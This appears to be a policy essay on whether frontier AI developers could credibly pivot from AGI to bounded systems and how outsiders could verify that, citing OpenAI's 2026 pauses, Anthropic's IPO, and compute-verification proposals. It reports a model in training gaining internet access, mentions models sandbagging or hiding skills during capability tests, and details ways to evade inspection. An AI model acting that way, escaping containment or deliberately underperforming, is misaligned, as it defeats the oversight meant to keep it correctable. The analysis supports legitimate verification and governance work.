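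Suleyman may well have meant what he wrote about human control. But his essay describes the kind of AI Microsoft wants without naming any training run the company will end or any limit that an outsider could measure. Microsoft could build almost anything without breaking its word, so the essay is closer to rebranding than to a pivot. To find out whether the company had changed its aims, a reader would have to look for work it had stopped.

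### Promises and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 Charter. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Under the Charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed, and the Charter set no penalty for getting these judgements wrong. International Business Times reports that Anthropic's published timeline puts recursive self-improvement in early 2027. Somebody at Anthropic might think this meets the condition. OpenAI, which is still competing, could reply that recursive self-improvement isn't AGI, that the timeline is too optimistic, or that Anthropic isn't careful enough. The clause deals with racing and has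 little to do with bounded systems, because even if OpenAI kept the promise, it would only move its effort to another AGI project.

Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards was closer to a restraint on its own research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

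Anthropic's leaders may have sincerely believed in the pledge when they made it, then changed their minds as competition grew, which Patell and Guest call a type shift. But the pledge was meant for exactly the situation in which a pause would be expensive. Anthropic had written the rule itself and could rewrite it, and no outsider had a veto or a right to compensation.

OpenAI did stop some training in August 2026, and doing so was a real sacrifice. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it spent two weeks without running the training that prepared its latest models for deployment, and restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

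The September pause was broader. After a model in training got access to the internet, OpenAI said it would halt other training, evaluation and use with software tools for its most capable models. It defined tool use broadly, so the pause covered much of what makes a model an agent and briefly looked a little like a retreat from agents to tools.

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (running the models inside the company). The quoted statement doesn't list evaluation or tool use separately, so an outsider can't be sure that every part of the pause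 ended on the same day.

As a condition of the restart, OpenAI now intends to train frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Its own AI agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training environments to the outside world. OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs to these services were good enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

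These pauses are evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay after a serious failure. They are weak evidence about whether it would give up general research, because a developer intent on building AGI would also want to stop its agents from escaping. The restart was consistent with what OpenAI had said it would do. Outsiders learned about it three weeks later, which would be uncomfortably late for a rival that had slowed down in response to the pauses.

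### Anthropic's shareholders

A public listing makes a pivot more expensive, even for a company whose shareholders have little power. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The opening price valued it at around $2 trillion.

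Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, describes unusual protection from investors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. On most other matters, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share.

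The board could therefore approve a pivot without fear that public shareholders would vote the board out. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes this as a problem, because shareholders have to trust the founders. The same control would make a pivot easier to reverse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the trust couldn't hold the company to a pivot they wanted to abandon.

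Anthropic also faces financial pressure that doesn't depend on votes. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Mowshowitz puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, while third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The company also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering. It could probably pay its bills for a while after a pivot, but eventually it would need to renegotiate the contracts or find a very profitable use for the chips.

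Some of its investors also sell it those chips and the computing that runs on them. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one. A pivot would reduce the value of their shares, and they might also lose a customer.

Employees would lose money as well. If the market valued a bounded Anthropic at a quarter of its opening value, someone with $4 million in shares would be left with $1 million. Staff who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders have to keep the rest for up to 180 days. Many employees presumably care about safety, and some might accept the loss. Employees are also among the people who, with the founders, could overrule the trust.

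A fall in the share price would be a poor costly signal of sincerity, because it would cost a sincere developer more than an insincere one. The sincere developer would bear the loss permanently, while the insincere one could expect the price to recover when it returned to AGI. The market's reaction would still be informative, because investors have money at stake. If the price barely moved after Anthropic announced a pivot, investors would probably be expecting the company either to do excellent business with bounded systems or to return to AGI.

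Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that it isn't planning a pivot. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that the core business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI improves itself, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also warns of existential risks in the filing. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race towards greater autonomy, even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

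On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that AI systems are safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His statement gave investors warning. But he promised only to control the pace of general research, and he and his colleagues will decide how long is necessary.

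Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, usefully asks whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks suggests that it will accept some commercial cost, but its revenue was still growing quickly and it had just raised more money than any company before it. Pausing would be harder after several bad quarters, with rivals ahead and chip bills due every month.

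## How outsiders could check that a pivot is carried out

OpenAI took three weeks to tell the public that it had resumed frontier training. A developer that abandoned its pivot would have more reason to keep quiet, so rivals and governments would need ways to find out for themselves.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verifying AI agreements, it helps to know where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the AIs trained on them can do. Outsiders could use this knowledge to check three claims: that the developer has stopped its large general training runs, that the work it declares as narrow is narrow, and that it hasn't moved its general work elsewhere. The last claim is especially hard to confirm because inspectors can't search everywhere a training run might be hidden.

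### Declared and undeclared work

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish a developer's declared work from its undeclared work. The developer reports its large groups of chips and everything it runs on them. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared jobs happened as described and obey the rules. To rule out large undeclared jobs, they also have to establish that the same chips did no other large job and that the developer has no other large groups of chips.

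A developer that wants to cheat needs only one gap in the checks. Suppose inspectors would catch a false description of a computing job 95% of the time, but an undeclared data centre only 20% of the time. The developer would use the undeclared data centre, and its chance of getting caught would stay at 20% even if the checks on declared jobs were perfect.

Baker and colleagues write about agreements between states and assume that a state may go to great lengths to deceive inspectors. A developer that wants people to believe in its pivot could let inspectors in, which would make its declared work much easier to check. Their methods cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced AI chips running for months. This includes frontier training but often not the training of a small narrow model.

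### Chip inventories

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. Chips are therefore easier to control than the other things a developer needs, such as data and algorithms, which take up almost no space. For this reason, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds its proposals around chips.

An inventory starts with the developer's list of its chips and their locations. Inspectors visit a random sample and compare the list with the manufacturers' sales records. If 2% of the listed chips were missing, a random check of 150 would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Baker and colleagues propose tracking samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, so that nobody could assemble a large undeclared group unnoticed. They expect difficulty with chips sold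 before tracking began.

An inventory shows where chips are, but not how they are being used. It also has to include rented chips, since a company can train a model without owning any. Financial audits could help find these. But according to MIRI, a training run somewhat smaller than those behind the near-frontier models of 2025 would cost around a million dollars, about 0.03% of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI each month. An auditor might easily overlook a run that small, but would be much less likely to miss one that cost $500 million.

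### Power and network monitoring

Power meters in a data centre show roughly how hard its chips are working. Inspectors can estimate how much computation the declared jobs require and compare that with the amount implied by the power readings. If the chips use more electricity than those jobs need, or the jobs seem unusually slow, the developer may be running something else.

This method is only as good as its margin of error. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and the developer uses them at 40% of that rate. In 30 days they perform

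10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 10%, the developer could hide 10²⁴ operations, enough to reach the limit at which MIRI's proposed agreement would ban a training run. With 100,000 chips, a 1% error would be enough.

Inspectors could also check whether network traffic matches the declared jobs. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, and a device on the network could record a sample of it. Baker and colleagues warn that a device with access to all the traffic between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced equipment. Devices placed farther from the chips are easier to install but have access to less of the traffic.

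Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They think a focused effort might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips within several months, although they admit the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are uncertain.

Monitoring features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. A serious flaw might force owners to replace the hardware, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

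### Classifying computing jobs

Measurements such as power use can also help inspectors tell whether a job is training a model or running a finished one. If a developer had promised that after a pivot it would sell only its existing general models, signs of a long training run on the chips that serve those models would be a reason to investigate.

Classification can't show what kind of model the developer is training. A protein model and a language model could produce similar readings on the same chips, and Baker and colleagues consider the method too coarse to enforce a rule against one particular kind of development. Reinforcement learning makes classification even harder because the model generates many attempts at an answer before each update to its weights, so much of the work resembles serving customers.

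Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether a developer's account makes commercial sense. They would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. But a company that had sincerely pivoted to weather forecasting might spend that much. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI describes how hard it is in general to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity.

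### Re-running sampled training steps

Inspectors could learn much more by repeating part of the training. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used. Inspectors choose an interval at random, load the weights from its start, run the same data through the same code, and compare the result with the weights the developer saved at the end of that interval. The two should match closely, though perhaps not exactly, because of small differences in chips and calculations.

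Suppose the developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeat 20 of them, which takes 2% of the original computation. If the developer had lied about one interval in ten, the inspectors would have an 88% chance of choosing at least one false interval (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it had lied about one in a hundred, the chance would fall to 18%.

This method gives unusually direct evidence that a model is narrow. If inspectors reproduce a protein model's weights from amino-acid sequences, they know what the model learned from. A clever developer might still forge records that pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as an unsolved problem. Re-running declared jobs can't reveal undeclared ones either, so inspectors also need power or network monitoring.

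Sampling is weakest where a small amount of data matters a lot. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. Just 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set is 100 billion tokens, and in the experiments on filtered protein models, the missing knowledge came back after fewer than 1.4 billion tokens of training.

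The developer would also have to show inspectors its weights and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre to protect them. While the developer trains its model, the developer's equipment produces short strings called cryptographic commitments, which can later be used to check whether the data has been changed but don't reveal it. The developer later sends the real data to the neutral data centre, where a program checks it against the commitments and runs the inspectors' tests. Neither side can see the other's secrets, and only the test results leave the centre.

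Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Part of the technology exists. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on private computing. But nobody has built the neutral data centre.

### Capability tests

Capability tests measure how well a finished model does on a set of tasks. For a narrow model, inspectors would look for skills it isn't supposed to have. For example, they could ask a model built for legal work to design an experiment or write a long program. They could repeat the tests with each new version.

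If a model fails a test, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill. The surrounding software might block the answer, or the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A skill can also remain in a model's weights without showing in its answers, as Lee and colleagues found with Korean. Inspectors should test the model without its product filters and also train a copy briefly on the forbidden subject. If the copy learns suspiciously fast, the skill was probably still there.

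Even a perfect test applies only to the models that inspectors receive. It can show that a declared model has broader abilities than the developer claims, but not that the developer has another model on an undeclared server.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with much the same access as employees and check the safety of frontier development. In a company that had pivoted, they could follow planning discussions, job schedules and internal results to check that it was building only bounded systems. They might notice that a project called a "coding model" was training on everything from medicine to history, which outsiders could not learn by measuring power use.

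Outside evaluators would see only the parts of the company that they knew about. The company could also end their access shortly before it broke its promise to pivot. The evaluators' contract could require public notice whenever the company reduces access, and let them publish their conclusions without its approval.

Outsiders need continuing access, not just a single investigation. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had to report on OpenAI's systems without verifying the company's repairs.

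### Audits and AVERI

An audit compares a company's claims with evidence from across the organisation, such as chip contracts, job records, staff assignments and test results. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-wrote both 2025 reports on verification, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of frontier developers. AVERI aims to help set standards but does not plan to conduct audits itself.

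*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" from a paper that Brundage and more than 30 others published alongside the institute's launch. Level 1 resembles the outside testing companies already arrange, in which testers have limited access. Level 4 would be "treaty grade", reliable enough for an international agreement. Checking a pivot would probably require something close to Level 4, because auditors would have to look for work on general systems that the company had a strong reason to hide.

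Brundage told Kahn that customers, insurers and investors might demand audits even without a law. Such demand could work for ordinary safety, since a hospital wants to know that the product it buys is reliable, but it would work less well for a pivot. The hospital may not care what else the company is training, and an investor might be pleased to learn that the company had secretly returned to AGI research. Regulators, or the contracts that bind the company to its pivot, would therefore have to require the audits.

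Few people know enough about both AI and auditing, and AI companies can offer them high salaries. Brundage suggests combining staff from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety organisations and universities. When it launched, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

### Whistleblowers

A large training run is hard to keep secret because many people have to work on it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies named in papers on their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as people who build and maintain data centres.

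Employees can report a violation only if they know what their company promised, so Baker and colleagues would let staff read some of its declarations in confidence. Staff would also have regular meetings in person with the inspectors, so that managers couldn't easily single out whoever had asked for a meeting. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Inspectors could interview other employees and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

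The two reports disagree about how far to rely on such evidence. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers, each of which could cover every part of the problem if it worked well, though they say it is unclear how effective each would be. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. This concern about personnel will matter more as AI takes over engineering work. Baker and colleagues mention training the AIs that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but the people running a secret project could remove that training.

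### Which methods exist today

| Method | Main use in checking a pivot | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Finding large groups of chips | Inspections could begin now, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Power monitoring | Finding undeclared work on known chips | Meters exist, but converting their readings into computation is still a research problem |
| Network monitoring | Checking declared jobs and finding others | The most complete version needs redesigned hardware |
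| Job classification | Telling training from customer use | Coarse methods only |
| Re-running training steps | Confirming how the developer made a declared model | The basic method exists, but defences against forged records are incomplete |
| Capability tests | Finding skills that a narrow model shouldn't have | In regular use, though models can hide skills |
| Embedded evaluators | Noticing changes of plan inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access |
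| Audits | Comparing claims with records | Limited outside testing exists, while "treaty grade" audits are a proposal |
| Whistleblower programmes | Finding anything that many employees know about | Ready to use |

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues concluded that states couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that a developer could split a large training run between many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. A cooperative company is easier to check than a hostile state. But if a company pivoted now, outsiders would still depend mainly on inspectors, evaluators and employees, because most of the technical methods are unfinished.

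### The agreement drafted at MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan for a general halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits AI training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

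| Size of the training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips while the coalition developed monitoring features that owners couldn't tamper with.

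The upper threshold is deliberately set below the training compute of many existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI argues that the limit should leave a margin because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, and it calls the numbers its current best guess. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 sets one at 10²⁶. Those laws add duties for developers who exceed the thresholds, whereas the agreement would forbid training above its limit.

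Limits on training alone would weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²³ in two years. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is thought to have cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

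The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think the coalition could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they suggest using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used only methods from an approved list, since a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Having to watch thousands of researchers is a serious drawback. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a private company controlling a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom.

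The draft exempts safe, application-specific work such as self-driving cars. It also assumes that the general systems of 2025 are safe enough to keep using. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that assumption, because they involved agents that developers had already trained, which a limit on new training would not affect.

### Compute caps in Aguirre's plan

Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation that developers use to train and run AI systems. The training cap would limit how powerful a new model can become, and the cap on running would limit how fast a system can work, so that its controller can keep up with it. The cap on running could also slow down agents that already exist.

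Aguirre's training cap is the upper limit of his licensing scheme, so developers could still get approval for powerful general systems below it. The MIRI draft would stop most of that work well below today's frontier. Aguirre would enforce his caps through law and security features in AI chips, much like those in modern phones. The chip features would be very convenient if they worked, but Baker and colleagues' findings on chip security suggest that inspectors shouldn't rely on them yet.

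### How quickly a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes less equipment than the number might suggest. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and it uses 40% of that capacity. Together they perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

The run then takes 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A developer with 100,000 such chips could finish in about seven hours.

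By the same calculation, 16 chips would need about five years. MIRI gives 730 days for 16 H100s, which implies that each chip does about 2.5 times as many useful operations per second. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so such estimates can easily differ by a factor of two or three. Either way, a run on so few chips would take unusually long, and MIRI thinks somebody might detect it. But MIRI also doubts that inspectors could reliably find groups as small as 16.

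### Scale and generality

A compute threshold measures the scale of a training run, not the breadth of the finished model. A common rule of thumb for language and sequence models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The rule gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI puts ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion weights, at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both used more compute than the threshold at which the MIRI agreement would ban training.

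Google's Gemma 2 includes a language model with about 9 billion weights, trained on 8 trillion tokens with the help of a larger model. Training it took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the limit, not counting the larger model's training. Yet it is a general model that can discuss history and write code.

| Model | Subject | Approximate training FLOP | Compared with 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Above |
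| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Above |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | General | 4.3 × 10²³ | Below |

So the threshold would forbid two narrow models, unless the coalition made an exception for them, and allow a general one under supervision. That may be reasonable in a plan to prevent superintelligence, since a small general model is much less dangerous than a frontier agent, and there are good reasons to supervise a powerful biological design model. But a developer couldn't use the threshold to define its pivot. It could keep making better general models below 10²⁴ FLOP, or exceed that limit for entirely narrow work.

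Inspectors would have to use the threshold as a trigger for closer examination. For a run like Evo 2's, they could check that the training data contained only DNA. For a small general model, they could ask whether the developer had trained it before announcing the pivot.

### Detection time and breakout time

Monitoring helps only if outsiders find a violation early enough to respond. Breakout time is how long a developer that abandoned its pivot would need to return to the frontier. Outsiders have

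time to respond = breakout time − detection time

Suppose training a frontier model takes 10²⁷ FLOP and the developer has kept 100,000 of the chips in the earlier calculation. Training one from scratch would take about 289 days. If the developer had also kept the weights of a strong general model, and updating that model took a tenth of the computation, it would need only about 29 days.

If inspectors check once a month and have a 20% chance of finding the violation each time, they would probably miss it if the developer still had its weights, because they would get at most one check in 29 days. If the developer had to start again, they would get nine checks in 289 days, which raises their chance to about 87% (1 − 0.8⁹). A developer that had also sold its chips would need more time to replace them.

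Baker and colleagues list steps that inspectors could take when a reading is suspicious but ambiguous, from asking for an explanation to investigating more intrusively or demanding a temporary halt at the data centre. Each step takes time, and a developer could delay the process by a month by answering questions slowly. The contract should therefore require the developer to stop the disputed job during the investigation.

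Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with states, because their agreement leaves existing chips in use and a state that withdrew might build a superintelligence quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to a decade or more, but people would lose much of the benefit of current AI. Scher and colleagues hope that strong verification and a readiness to intervene would make up for the shorter warning. A company that keeps its chips to build medical or scientific tools makes a similar tradeoff.

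### South Africa and the Soviet Union

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and began dismantling them around 1990. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk publicly admitted in March 1993 that the weapons had existed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited former weapons sites, interviewed people who had worked on the programme, and compared the remaining uranium with the enrichment plant's records. They found no sign that South Africa had kept a weapon or hidden any material.

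The inspectors hadn't watched the dismantling, and officials had already destroyed many of the design documents. But the government let the inspectors go where they asked, and they could measure the uranium. South Africa also no longer wanted the weapons, so its government had good reasons to keep to the decision the inspectors were checking.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The convention did not provide for inspections. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of what they knew about Biopreparat only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to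 Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Civilian work was good cover for the Soviet biological weapons programme because vaccines and biological weapons can require the same equipment and skills. A developer could likewise use the same chips for a protein model at some times and a general model at others. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people yet stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, which is a reason not to expect too much from whistleblowers. But Soviet scientists faced far greater danger if they spoke than an employee in California would, and few could leave the country.

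Frontier AI training gives inspectors and intelligence agencies more to find than biological weapons work does. Training needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while a weapons laboratory can be quite small. This advantage ends with the training run, because the finished weights might fit on a few ordinary drives and anyone with enough chips could use them immediately.

The comparison with South Africa also fails for disposal. Inspectors could weigh uranium, and a country that had given up its stock would need a long time to produce more. But if a developer deleted its general models in front of inspectors, they could confirm only that the files were gone from those machines. They could not rule out that an engineer had copied them to another.
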